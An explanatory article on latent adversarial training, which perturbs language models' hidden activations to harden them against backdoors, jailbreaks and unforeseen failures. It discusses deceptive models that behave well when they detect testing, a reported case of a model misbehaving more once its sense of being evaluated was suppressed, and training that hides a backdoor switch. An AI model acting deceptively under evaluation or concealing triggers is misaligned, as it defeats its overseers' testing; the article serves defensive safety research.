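# Latent adversarial training of language models by perturbing hidden activations

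## What hidden activations are and how adversarial training works

Latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes a neural network, which means training an already working model further, so that it keeps behaving well when its internal calculations are disturbed. The disturbances come from an optimisation procedure called the adversary, which runs only during training. It makes small changes to the network's hidden, or "latent", activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output, and it chooses changes that make the network behave badly.

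Researchers use latent adversarial training (LAT) on large language models because ordinary fine-tuning leaves gaps. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, but users may still find wordings that elicit them. Older adversarial training searches for inputs that cause such failures and trains the model on them. LAT leaves the input unchanged and instead searches for perturbations to the model's hidden activations that cause failures.

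### From a prompt to a prediction

A language model takes a text and gives each possible next word a probability. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which an example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write a longer text, the model picks one word, appends it and repeats the calculation. A chatbot generates all its answers this way, including refusals.

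A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Each token has an ID number, which the model uses to look up an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) with hundreds to thousands of entries. From this point on, the model does arithmetic on vectors and no longer uses the text.

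Most of that arithmetic happens in a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding and passes through a stack of layers, 12 in some small models and 96 or more in large ones. At each layer, components read the vector, compute an update and add it back in. Some components, the feedforward networks, work on one position at a time. The others are attention heads, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, describe as moving information from one position's stream into another's. Barolo gives the example of the word "bank", which enters the model as the same vector whether the sentence is about a river or a deposit. By the top of the stack, the vectors for the two meanings are very different because attention has brought in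 information from the neighbouring words.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the state of the residual stream after any layer as the sum of the starting vector and every update so far, and notes that the components have no other channel for communicating across layers and positions. This makes the stream an obvious place to attack. If an adversary adds a vector at layer 8, later layers read the altered sum, and attention heads carry the change to later positions. The added vector stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it.

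The model converts the last layer's vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives the example's scores as 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that".

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion of them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are numbers that exist only while the model is processing a particular prompt, so editing them changes only the answer to that prompt. LAT makes such edits to work out how to update the weights, which changes the model itself.

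### Loss, gradients and the adversary

Training a language model requires a measure of its error, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the text. If the correct word after "So long and thanks for" is "all", and the model gave it a probability of 0.44, the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the correct word is "that", which the model gave a lower probability, the loss is about 2.53. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number the loss depends on, and each slope is how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Gradient descent trains the model by moving every weight a small step against its slope.

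The backward pass that gives slopes for the weights can also give them for the activations and, where the input consists of numbers, for the input. Someone who wants the model to fail can then hold the weights fixed and change either the activations or the input in the direction that increases the loss.

Image classifiers turned out to be very vulnerable to this: changes to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make a good classifier name the wrong object. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote attack and defence as a single problem:

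min over θ of the average over examples (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation in the formula is the attack. It holds the weights θ fixed and searches the allowed set S for the perturbation δ that gives the highest loss L on the input x with correct answer y. The outer minimisation is the defence, which changes θ to reduce the loss under that perturbation. In practice the two alternate. The adversary perturbs some training examples, the trainer takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights as if the perturbed examples were normal data, and the adversary starts again on the updated model.

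This formulation appealed to Mądry and colleagues because it specifies a guarantee. If the loss is small for every perturbation in S, then by definition no attack from S can succeed. It is difficult to confirm that the loss is small for every perturbation, because the inner problem has many separate peaks and any practical search may miss the highest.

The set S is usually a ball, meaning all perturbations δ up to a certain size ε, written ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The norm ‖δ‖ is a rule that turns the list of numbers in δ into a single length. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the perturbation (3, 4) has an L2 norm of 5. Mądry and colleagues used the L∞ norm, which is the largest entry ignoring sign, so the same perturbation has an L∞ norm of 4. The L∞ norm lets the adversary change every pixel by up to ε at once, while the L2 norm limits the combined change,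 which the adversary can concentrate on a few entries or spread thinly over many.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search the ball. The adversary computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, takes a step that raises the loss, and, if the step has carried δ outside the ball, moves it back to the nearest allowed point. Then it repeats. Suppose the L2 bound is 2 and a step lands on (1.8, 2.4), which has length 3. Multiplying both entries by 2/3 gives (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2 and points the same way. (The name says "descent" although the adversary is climbing, because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

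Mądry and colleagues tested how reliable this search is by starting PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball for each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers, so the team conjectured that other attacks relying on gradients alone would not do much better. Their best network for handwritten digits kept over 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, but accuracy on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, was only 46%. These experiments all used image classifiers, so they do not show whether PGD searches a language model's activations as reliably.

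### Moving the attack from text to activations

Gradient search suits images because it relies on small changes, and a slightly brighter pixel is still a valid pixel. Tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed gradually. If token 5847 is "cat", there is no token 5847.3, and token 5848 may be an unrelated word. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that tokenization is not differentiable, so gradient methods cannot directly produce an attack in text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) also treats optimisation over discrete tokens as a central difficulty, one that has led researchers to devise separate attacks on characters, words and sentences.

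Searching for adversarial text takes a lot of computation. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained one model against adversarial text and another against perturbed hidden activations. Training against text needed more than 700 times as many passes through the network.

Vectors have no gaps between valid values. Any activation plus any small δ is another list of numbers, and the rest of the network will process it. To write this down, researchers cut the model in two at some layer. The first part, f, takes the text x and returns activations; for Sheshadri and colleagues these form a table with one row per token position and one column per entry of the vector. The second part, g, takes the activations and returns output probabilities, so the whole model is g(f(x)). Casper and colleagues set the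 two training objectives next to each other, here for a single example:

Input: min over θ of max over δ of L(g(f(x + δ)), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Latent: min over θ of max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Input and latent adversarial training differ only in where δ is added. In the input version, the adversary adds δ before f runs, which makes sense for an image but not, strictly, for a sentence. In the latent version, f runs on the unaltered prompt, the adversary adds δ to the result, and g takes the sum as its input. Each training example gets its own δ. The weights θ include those of both f and g, so the outer step can adjust either part.

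The researcher chooses where to cut the network. A cut straight after the embedding lookup gives an embedding-space attack, and Casper and colleagues regard word embeddings as the network's first latent state. A higher cut gives the adversary vectors that already contain information from the context, as with the two banks. In either case, for a 20-token prompt and vectors of 4,000 entries, δ consists of 80,000 numbers, and PGD can adjust all of them at every step.

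The adversary in the latent objective above is untargeted, meaning it pushes the model away from the right answer but not towards any particular wrong one. Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted adversary, which pushes towards a specified unwanted output. The basic search has otherwise changed little. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still defines LAT as optimisation over a neighbourhood of the hidden states. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) runs the inner search as PGD under an L2 bound with 16 steps, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) does the same with 8.

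### What the perturbations stand in for

A person using a chatbot through a website can't carry out such an attack, because they can only type text and cannot edit the residual stream. Casper and colleagues say explicitly that they are not concerned with attackers who have that kind of access. Their threat model, the statement of what a defence is supposed to defend against, covers failures that developers did not foresee and that appear after release. These include backdoors, which are behaviours planted in training that appear only when a particular trigger is present, and jailbreaks, which are prompts or other inputs that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. They also include kinds of attack that nobody has tried yet, and very rare events.

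A prompt can affect a model's output only through its hidden activations, so perturbing the activations can stand in for unfamiliar prompts. A model that behaves well under a wide range of perturbations may also behave well when an unfamiliar prompt changes its activations. Low loss under latent perturbations is not enough to confirm this hypothesis, which needs testing on actual triggers and attacks. Casper and colleagues therefore evaluate their models on planted backdoors and on kinds of input attack they left out of training.

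Leaving out attackers who edit activations is reasonable for a model that runs only on a company's servers. It is a bigger omission for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and alter the activations directly.

The change of threat model also weakens the guarantee that made the min-max formulation attractive for images. Even a perfect solution to the latent problem would guarantee the model's behavior only for activations within ε of those that the training prompts produce. A new jailbreak may push the activations well outside that region, where the guarantee does not apply.

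## Why perturbing activations may expose failures that text searches miss

Some failures of a language model are practically impossible to find by trying prompts. Suppose a model misbehaves only on text that contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. A capable model could check a proposed pair by multiplying the two numbers, but no realistic search over prompts will find the right pair. The model behaves equally well on every wrong pair, so failed attempts can't guide the search.

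The example is an extreme version of a more ordinary worry, that a model may behave well when it detects that it is being trained, and behave differently once people use it.

### Attacking a description of the input

In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested making the adversary's job easier by letting it supply a pseudo-input, which is a condition that an input might satisfy, instead of an actual input. For example, "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a pseudo-input that anyone can write without knowing the factors. If the trainer can work out that the model would misbehave on such a text, it can penalise the model for that. This approach became known as relaxed adversarial training.

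Christiano wanted pseudo-inputs to meet two conditions. It must still be reasonably easy for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and it must be easy for the adversary to find one that exposes a bad model. The first condition excludes descriptions like "whatever inputs would make the model want to kill everyone", because every model would fail on those by definition.

Hubinger (2019) tried to turn the idea into a training procedure in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The model should behave acceptably on every input but needs high reward only on average. An overseer estimates how likely the model is to behave unacceptably on a pseudo-input, and the trainer adds a penalty to the loss based on that estimate. The overseer has to look inside the model to predict its behaviour on inputs that nobody can produce, and Hubinger concluded that the approach depends on better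 tools for doing this.

### The Surgeon and the switch

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposed a more mechanical version. It calls the model being trained the Agent and the adversary the Surgeon. After the Agent processes an input and produces an output, the Surgeon looks for a change to the Agent's activations that raises its loss. The trainer then updates the Agent's weights while treating that change as a constant. Jermyn pictured the Surgeon as a fairly simple search procedure that follows gradients or tries random edits, because a large neural network in that role might have goals of its own and could train the Agent to share them.

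The Surgeon can trigger the misbehavior without solving the hard problem of factoring. If the Agent misbehaves only on the correct factors, some activations in the middle of the network should carry the result of the check, which later layers use. If the Surgeon sets those activations to the values they would have after a successful check, the Agent misbehaves on an ordinary prompt, and the trainer can train against that behavior.

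Jermyn compared the Surgeon's edits to intrusive thoughts. The aim is an Agent that doesn't act on a thought of hurting people even when something forces the thought on it. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) makes a related argument that activations represent high-level concepts more abstractly than text does, so training at the activation level may produce more persistent changes than training on inputs.

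Anthropic found that during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, the model's internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger. These representations were active on a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes experiments that inhibited the model's representations of being under evaluation, both in honeypot scenarios, which give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave, and in longer audits. According to the news site Transformer, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model then mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) gives a figure of 8% misaligned behaviour in one trial with one vector, compared with almost none in standard safety tests.

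The ordinary tests had missed this behaviour because the model could distinguish them from real use by their text. That is good evidence for the general idea behind the Surgeon, but weaker evidence for LAT, because Anthropic's researchers chose which concepts to suppress, whereas LAT's adversary has to find such a direction by following the loss. In its assessment of the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations still appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

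### When safety in the ball implies safety on text

LAT limits the adversary to a ball of radius ε, and the value of the method depends on what that ball contains. With f and g again standing for the parts of the model below and above the cut, suppose training has succeeded completely on a prompt x. Then for any other text x′ the following coverage condition holds:

If g(f(x) + δ) is safe for every ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε, then g(f(x′)) is safe.

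To prove this, let δ = f(x′) − f(x). This δ is inside the ball, and f(x) + δ = f(x′). The model is therefore safe on x′, even though nobody found x′ or trained on it.

If the adversary can perturb only some token positions, the proof requires the two texts' activations to match exactly at all the others, and x′ to have the same number of tokens as x. For an answer longer than one token, δ must also cover the answer's positions, because the lower layers at those positions still attend to the original x. "Safe" here means safe by the standard that applies to x, so if x is a request for bomb-making instructions and a harmless chemistry question falls inside its ball, the same proof shows that the model will refuse the chemistry question.

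Suppose the switch is a single activation that is 0 on ordinary text and 10 on text with the correct factors, and the model misbehaves when it exceeds 5. With ε = 2, the adversary can raise the activation on ordinary text only to 2. The model behaves well everywhere in the ball, so the training loss is low and the weights hardly change. The model still misbehaves on text with the correct factors, because f(x′) is at least 10 away from f(x) and the coverage condition doesn't apply.

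One of the replies to Jermyn described this problem. The adversary might get around it by making small changes to many earlier activations that feed the switch. If the switch adds up 100 of them, raising each by 0.2 has an L2 norm of 2 and raises the switch by 20, which is more than enough to set it off. But checking a factorisation is more complicated than adding. As the reply pointed out, the only small changes that set off such a switch might be ones that imitate the correct factors, and to find those the adversary would have to factor RSA-2048.

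A larger ball can include perturbations that turn on the switch, but PGD may still miss them. Suppose ε = 6 and the switch affects later layers only through a ReLU, a common component that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, here 5. Below 5 the slope is zero, so the gradient carries no information about the switch. Random starting points hardly help, because a random vector of length 6 with 4,000 entries has a typical entry of about 0.1, far below 5. PGD would return a harmless perturbation, and the trainer would wrongly conclude that the ball was safe.

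In general, the loss PGD finds is a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball. The coverage condition requires safety for every δ, but LAT checks only the ones PGD visits.

### How much an adversary can force

An adversary that can change activations by any amount could always trigger a hidden failure, but it could also make the model do anything else. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much output such an attack can control in models with between 33 million and 2.8 billion weights. The attack adds vectors to the activations of the first few tokens, right after the embedding layer, and adjusts them over 300 gradient steps to make the model continue a random context with a random string of target tokens. Fort recorded how long the target string could get before the attack's success rate fell to 50%.

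An attacker who controlled the activations of one token could dictate about 24 output tokens exactly in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million weights. The number was about 128 in the 1.4-billion-weight version and about 105 in the 2.8-billion-weight version. In Pythia-70M, the attack was as strong with 100 tokens of unrelated context between the edited activations and the output as with none. With about 2,000 tokens between them, the attacker could still dictate 8 output tokens.

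An attacker who replaced tokens in Pythia-70M's input text needed to change about 8 to force one output token, so the activation attack was about 200 times as strong per token. Fort attributes the gap to how much each attacker can change. A token is one of about 50,000 options, or roughly 16 bits, while the activation vector at one position in Pythia-70M has 512 entries of 16 bits each. Per bit, the text attack was more efficient. It needed about 8 input bits to control one output bit, while the activation attack needed 22.

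One commenter on Jermyn's post doubted that editing a model's internal state would be any easier than finding adversarial inputs. Fort's results show that it is much easier when the goal is to force a particular output. But this is also a problem for LAT, because the targets were random strings of tokens that none of the models had any tendency to write. If an adversary can force those, its ability to force bomb-making instructions is no evidence that the model has a hidden disposition to provide them. Jermyn anticipated this problem and argued for several limits on the Surgeon's edits. Fort set no limit on the size of the perturbation and left bounded attacks for later work, so these results don't show how much an adversary can force when the perturbation is limited to a given size.

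### Whether any prompt reaches a perturbed state

A harmful perturbation that the adversary finds inside the ball would be more worrying if some prompt could put the model in the same state. Mishra and colleagues prove that, in a strict sense, no prompt can. They study activation steering, which adds the same vector to the activations at every token position to change a model's behaviour.

Intuitively, all possible prompts can be listed, and each gives a single point in a continuous space of activations. These reachable points are isolated, with gaps between them, and adding a vector to one will normally land in a gap. The formal proof assumes that the network is real-analytic in its weights, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every point, which is true for networks built from smooth components such as GELU. It also assumes that the initial weights are drawn at random from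 a continuous distribution and that training takes a finite number of gradient steps. Nikolaou and colleagues had already shown in 2025 that, under these assumptions, two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activations.

Mishra and colleagues extend that result to steered activations. Their proof covers both random steering vectors and the usual kind, which is the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. One can choose a vector that makes the steered activation exactly match another prompt's activation, but the two sequences then almost surely diverge at the next token.

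"Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random draw of the weights. The theorem concerns exact equality, so it doesn't contradict the coverage condition. Similarly, a random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, even though there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. The ball around f(x) does contain f(x′) for every sufficiently similar text x′. LAT's adversary can reach these points because it can add a different vector at each position, but in practice it will land elsewhere in the ball.

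A single prompt whose activations come close to f(x) + δ may be enough to cause a failure, even if no prompt reaches that point exactly. A network's output probabilities vary continuously with its activations, so if the model clearly misbehaves at f(x) + δ, it also misbehaves in some small region around that point. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close prompts come to such points.

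Counting the possible texts partly explains why perturbing activations may expose failures that text searches miss. In the earlier example of a 20-token prompt, δ has 80,000 entries, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 texts of that length. Balls of radius ε/2 around the activations of all these texts would together fill less than one part in 10^23,000 of the adversary's ball, so nearly every point in that ball is more than ε/2 from the activations of any 20-token text. However, PGD doesn't pick points at random, and the directions that change a model's behaviour may well be the ones in which changing the text also moves the activations.

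Mishra and colleagues looked for matching prompts in three small chat models, the largest with about a billion weights. They used ten test prompts for each of two steering vectors, one that suppresses refusal and one that gives the model an "evil" persona. Their first experiment used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations in all three models, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and that prompt always produced unsteered behaviour.

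SipIt considers only prompts of the original length, so a second experiment put between 1 and 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test prompt, a known jailbreak called many-shot jailbreaking. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct started to comply, as it does under steering. But its activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and moved further away as examples were added. In the other two models the distance rose less. Steering and many-shot jailbreaking seem to produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms, so using LAT to train against one may leave a model vulnerable to the other.

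Unlike those two experiments, Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, searched directly for text that brings a model close to a steered state. Akar steered each model with a vector that makes it answer in German, and recorded the resulting activations at four layers on the formatting tokens between the user's prompt and the answer. Akar then searched for a 20-token suffix to the prompt that would bring the unsteered model's activations as close to these as possible. On 30 English prompts, the suffixes produced German answers 86.7% of the time in Gemma-2-2B and 96.7% in Qwen3-1.7B. Adding the vector itself at the same positions in Gemma produced them 90% of the time.

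So text can reproduce nearly all of a steering vector's effect without an exact match. But German is an easy case, because a user can ask for an answer in German, so we know in advance that some prompt has the desired effect. We don't know whether any prompt has the same effect as a perturbation that PGD found.

### Turning perturbations back into text

Several tools from 2026 translate activations into text, and researchers could use them to check what LAT's perturbations correspond to. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write text whose activations point in a given residual stream direction. The training reward is the cosine similarity between the text's activations and that direction, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On activations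 from real text not used in training, the model reached 0.80 with one attempt and 0.87 with the best of 64, after subtracting the average activation. Searching 10 million tokens of existing text gave 0.60.

These scores measure only direction, while LAT's bound is a distance. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.87 are still about half their length apart, which could easily exceed ε. The tool also failed to activate 6.5% of 512 features, which are directions that a separate algorithm had picked out as meaningful, in any of 64 attempts.

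One of the tests closely resembles the RSA-2048 example. De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted 48 backdoors in a model, each of which made it produce certain words after a trigger by reading one direction in the residual stream and writing another. The trigger was an ordinary word such as "Norway" for 32 of them and a three-digit code for the other 16. When the tool received the direction that a backdoor reads, it named the trigger in 69% of samples for ordinary words and 0% for codes. When it received the direction that a backdoor writes, it named the planted words in 85% of samples for ordinary-word triggers and 21% for codes. A perturbation can therefore reveal what a backdoor does even when the tool can't recover the text that activates it. Jermyn's argument relies on this asymmetry, although the researchers supplied the right direction and LAT's adversary would have to find it.

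Natural language autoencoders describe an activation instead of writing text that would produce it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one model turns an activation into a description and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The rebuilt activations account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals, and the descriptions sometimes contain invented details. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to differences between activations, and a perturbation is such a difference. Comparing models that had learned to conceal a secret word with the original models revealed the word for most of the concealing models.

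That could tell a researcher roughly what a perturbation is about, but not whether a user could cause it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the rebuilt activation is the state of a layer after the model reads a fixed prompt containing the description, which is a different situation from the one described.

### Whether robustness carries over to text

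If most of the ball is unreachable, LAT's adversary probably visits mostly states that no user could cause. Training on these states may be wasted effort, and could make the model handle the states that do arise less well. A model that is safe throughout the ball is also safe at the reachable states near f(x), with some margin, because the ball contains them. But if the model has become safe only at the unreachable points that PGD visits, that does not guarantee safety on text inputs.

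A comparison by Mishra and colleagues suggests that LAT can help against text attacks without providing the guarantee that motivates it. They took 572 harmful requests and forced each answer to begin with the word "Here", which tends to lead into compliance. They also tested steering, which uses a vector to edit the model's activations. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the usual refusal phrases. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the "Here" attack worked 92.8% of the time and steering worked 99.0% of the time. On a version that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained with LAT, the "Here" attack never worked, but steering still worked 91.0% of the time. The LAT model was clearly not safe against activation edits in general, though the steering vector may have been larger than any perturbation used in its training. The comparison also covers only one crude text attack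 and uses a crude measure of success.

Training against continuous perturbations can also fail to improve on plain text training. *SecPO* (2026) describes experiments in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material a model reads, such as a web page. The training used pairs of better and worse answers. With ordinary text examples, 1.8% of attacks on the trained model succeeded. With six set-ups that added embedding-space attacks during training, between 2.2% and 7.0% succeeded. This isn't a direct test of perturbations deeper in the network.

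*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why perturbing vectors in training might protect against attacks in text, at least in a simplified setting. It analyses linear transformers, a simplified design that allows exact mathematics, on the task of fitting a line from examples in the prompt. Training perturbs the embeddings within some radius, and at test time an attacker adds a hostile suffix to the prompt. The paper proves an upper bound on the damage the suffix can do, and the bound falls as the training radius grows.

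According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues found in 2025, both in theory and in practice, that training on adversarial suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes that are quadratically longer. If that holds, training on fairly short attacks can also protect against long ones.

The theory covers a linear transformer fitting lines, which is very different from LAT on a chatbot. Fitting lines has no equivalent of a hidden switch, and lowering an upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee that the actual error falls. The theory also perturbs embeddings, before the model has combined any words. The case for attacking deeper layers rests on the more abstract concepts that form there, and this linear model has nothing comparable.

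### Removing the switch or moving it out of reach

The replies to Jermyn raised two more objections. The first was that the proposal seems to assume deception develops gradually. A model would have to be slightly deceptive, with a switch that could still be found through small edits, before it became deceptive enough to disguise its internals. Jermyn agreed that this was an assumption, and thought it less likely to hold for a system assembled from pre-trained parts than for one trained from scratch. The commenter suggested training the Surgeon in step with the Agent so that it doesn't fall behind, and Jermyn liked the idea.

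Bad behaviour might also appear abruptly as the activations change. Outputs vary continuously with activations, but they can do so arbitrarily steeply. A model could behave well when the switch is at 4.99 and badly at 5.01, with nothing at 4.99 to indicate that the adversary is close.

The second objection was that training might hide the switch instead of removing it. Suppose an adversary with ε = 6 flips the earlier switch, which has a threshold of 5. Gradient descent then changes the weights to reduce the loss under that perturbation. It could break the link between the switch and the bad behaviour, which is what the trainer wants. It could also scale the switch up by a factor of ten, so that the activation is 100 on the correct factors and the threshold is 50. The adversary could then no longer flip the switch, and the training loss would be just as low. No training example contains the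 factors, so the data don't favour the first solution over the second.

One commenter thought this unlikely because a model would need to know about and control its own activations to hide anything. In the example above, the model needs neither, because ordinary gradient descent is enough. Another commenter argued that the bad behaviour only has to end up slightly beyond what the Surgeon can identify. Jermyn accepted that this can happen, but hoped that genuine robustness would be easier to learn than concealment.

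Jermyn also argued that LAT can't make a model safe once it has become robustly deceptive, so developers would have to apply it from the start of training, while any switch is still simple enough to find. In LAT experiments on language models since 2024, researchers have mostly fine-tuned finished models.

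## Earlier methods for image classifiers and word embeddings

Researchers were perturbing hidden activations during training years before anyone applied the idea to chatbots, but usually for other goals. Some wanted models that made fewer mistakes on ordinary data, and others wanted image classifiers that could withstand small changes to the pixels. Researchers later used LAT on language models to prevent kinds of failure that the training examples don't include. Progress on one of these goals can make another harder to achieve, so the early results are only indirect evidence for LAT.

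### Reusing gradients to improve accuracy

A large network can overfit, matching its training images so closely that it does worse on new ones. In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan, Chellappa and colleagues (2018) tried to reduce overfitting by perturbing activations throughout the network. After each batch of training images, their method stores the sign of the loss's slope with respect to each activation at the chosen layers. When the next batch reaches one of those layers, the method multiplies the stored signs by ε and adds the results to the activations. For example, if the slopes are 0.003, −0.02 and 0.001, it stores 1, −1 and 1, and with ε = 0.1 it adds 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1. The backward pass for this second batch updates the weights and replaces the stored signs. After training, the network runs without the perturbations.

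This needs no extra backward pass, because the one that training already runs on each batch to update the weights also computes the gradients with respect to the activations. Ordinary adversarial training needs at least one more per batch, because it has to find a perturbation before it can train on the perturbed batch.

The drawback is that each perturbation was computed for different images. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that perturbations of hidden activations carry over well from one image to another. They tested this on a small network that had not been adversarially trained and that classified 92.4% of CIFAR10 photographs correctly. Adding the stored signs at every layer with ε = 0.1 cut its accuracy to 21.7%, while adding them only to the pixels had almost no effect.

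They also compared stored perturbations with random ones of the same strength on a normally trained VGG network, a standard image classifier. Two classes of image remained easy to separate in the network's last hidden layer under random perturbations, whereas the network confused them under the stored ones. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters in an attack, but the comparison doesn't show whether random noise would work less well in training, because the network was trained without either kind of perturbation.

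The accuracy gains were mostly modest. In a toy experiment, a network with two hidden layers classified greyscale CIFAR10 images with 39.5% accuracy after ordinary training, 40.5% after training with perturbed inputs and 43.3% after training with perturbed layers. In larger networks tested on the colour images, perturbing layers raised accuracy from 92.1% to 92.65% for VGG and from 91.5% to 94.1% for ResNet-56, a deeper design. On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, ResNet-56 improved from 68.2% to 71.4%. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the accuracy of AlexNet, an older network, rose from 56.1% to 59.2%.

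Another of their experiments shows why accuracy on clean images and resistance to attack need to be considered separately. Without adversarial training, a CIFAR10 network scored 89.4% on clean images and 34.7% on images under a fairly strong pixel attack. Training with layer perturbations raised these scores to 91.2% and 68.4%. Training with pixel perturbations raised the score under attack further, to 77.1%, but lowered the score on clean images to 88.7%.

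### Weak hidden layers in robust classifiers

A network can resist pixel attacks even if its upper layers are fragile, as long as its lower layers shrink the effect of any pixel change. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) looked for fragile upper layers in classifiers trained with the PGD method of Mądry and colleagues. They ran PGD on the activations at a hidden layer, with the bound ε set in proportion to how far adversarial images moved those activations on average. The part of the network above that layer was generally less accurate under this attack than the whole network was under a pixel attack. The vulnerability grew with the depth of the attacked layer, except in the last few layers.

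Their remedy was a short round of fine-tuning, which they called Latent Adversarial Training, three years before Jermyn used the name. At each step, one PGD search perturbs the pixels and another perturbs the activations at one hidden layer. The trainer then minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

ω × (loss under the pixel attack) + (1 − ω) × (loss under the hidden-layer attack)

The best ω on CIFAR10 was 0.2, which puts most of the weight on the hidden layer. After two passes through the training images, accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack on the pixels was 53.8%. Continuing pixel-only training for the same time gave 47.1%, and replacing the hidden-layer attack with random noise gave 47.0%. Accuracy on clean images was also slightly higher, at 87.8% against 87.3%. The noise result shows that the adversary's search added robustness that merely disturbing the layer did not.

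These figures are for the best layer, so they could overstate the benefit, but choosing one of four layers at random at each step did almost as well, at 53.5%. The benefit varied on other datasets. Accuracy under attack rose from 22.7% to 27.0% on CIFAR100, but only from 93.75% to 94.2% on handwritten digits, where there was little room to improve. On a simplified version of ImageNet, it rose from 17.5% to 22.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about two percentage points.

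Kumari and colleagues' way of choosing ε is also relevant to the coverage condition, because it relied on examples of the attacks they were worried about. They used these examples to measure how far the activations moved, which isn't possible when defending against an unknown jailbreak.

### Preventing the collapse of one-step training

PGD training is slow because every training step includes several attack steps. The fast gradient sign method needs less computation because it takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's signs. However, models trained this way can suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which they suddenly lose all resistance to stronger attacks partway through training. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, reproduced this on CIFAR10. Their one-step model scored 87.4% on clean images and 0.01% under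 a 50-step PGD attack with 10 restarts.

The single step finds a good attack only if the loss rises roughly linearly from the original image to the edge of the ball. But training can produce a curved loss that is low at the full step and high at smaller perturbations. The one-step attack never tries those smaller perturbations, so their high loss doesn't show up in the training loss.

Park and Lee added perturbations at two hidden layers to the one on the pixels. One backward pass gives the slopes at all three places, and the method adds η times their signs at each, where η is the step size. The network then processes the image with all three perturbations in place, and the trainer updates the weights. To see what this does to the loss, let h be the activations at one layer and ∇L the slopes of the loss there. For a small perturbation δ,

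L(h + δ) ≈ L(h) + ∇L · δ

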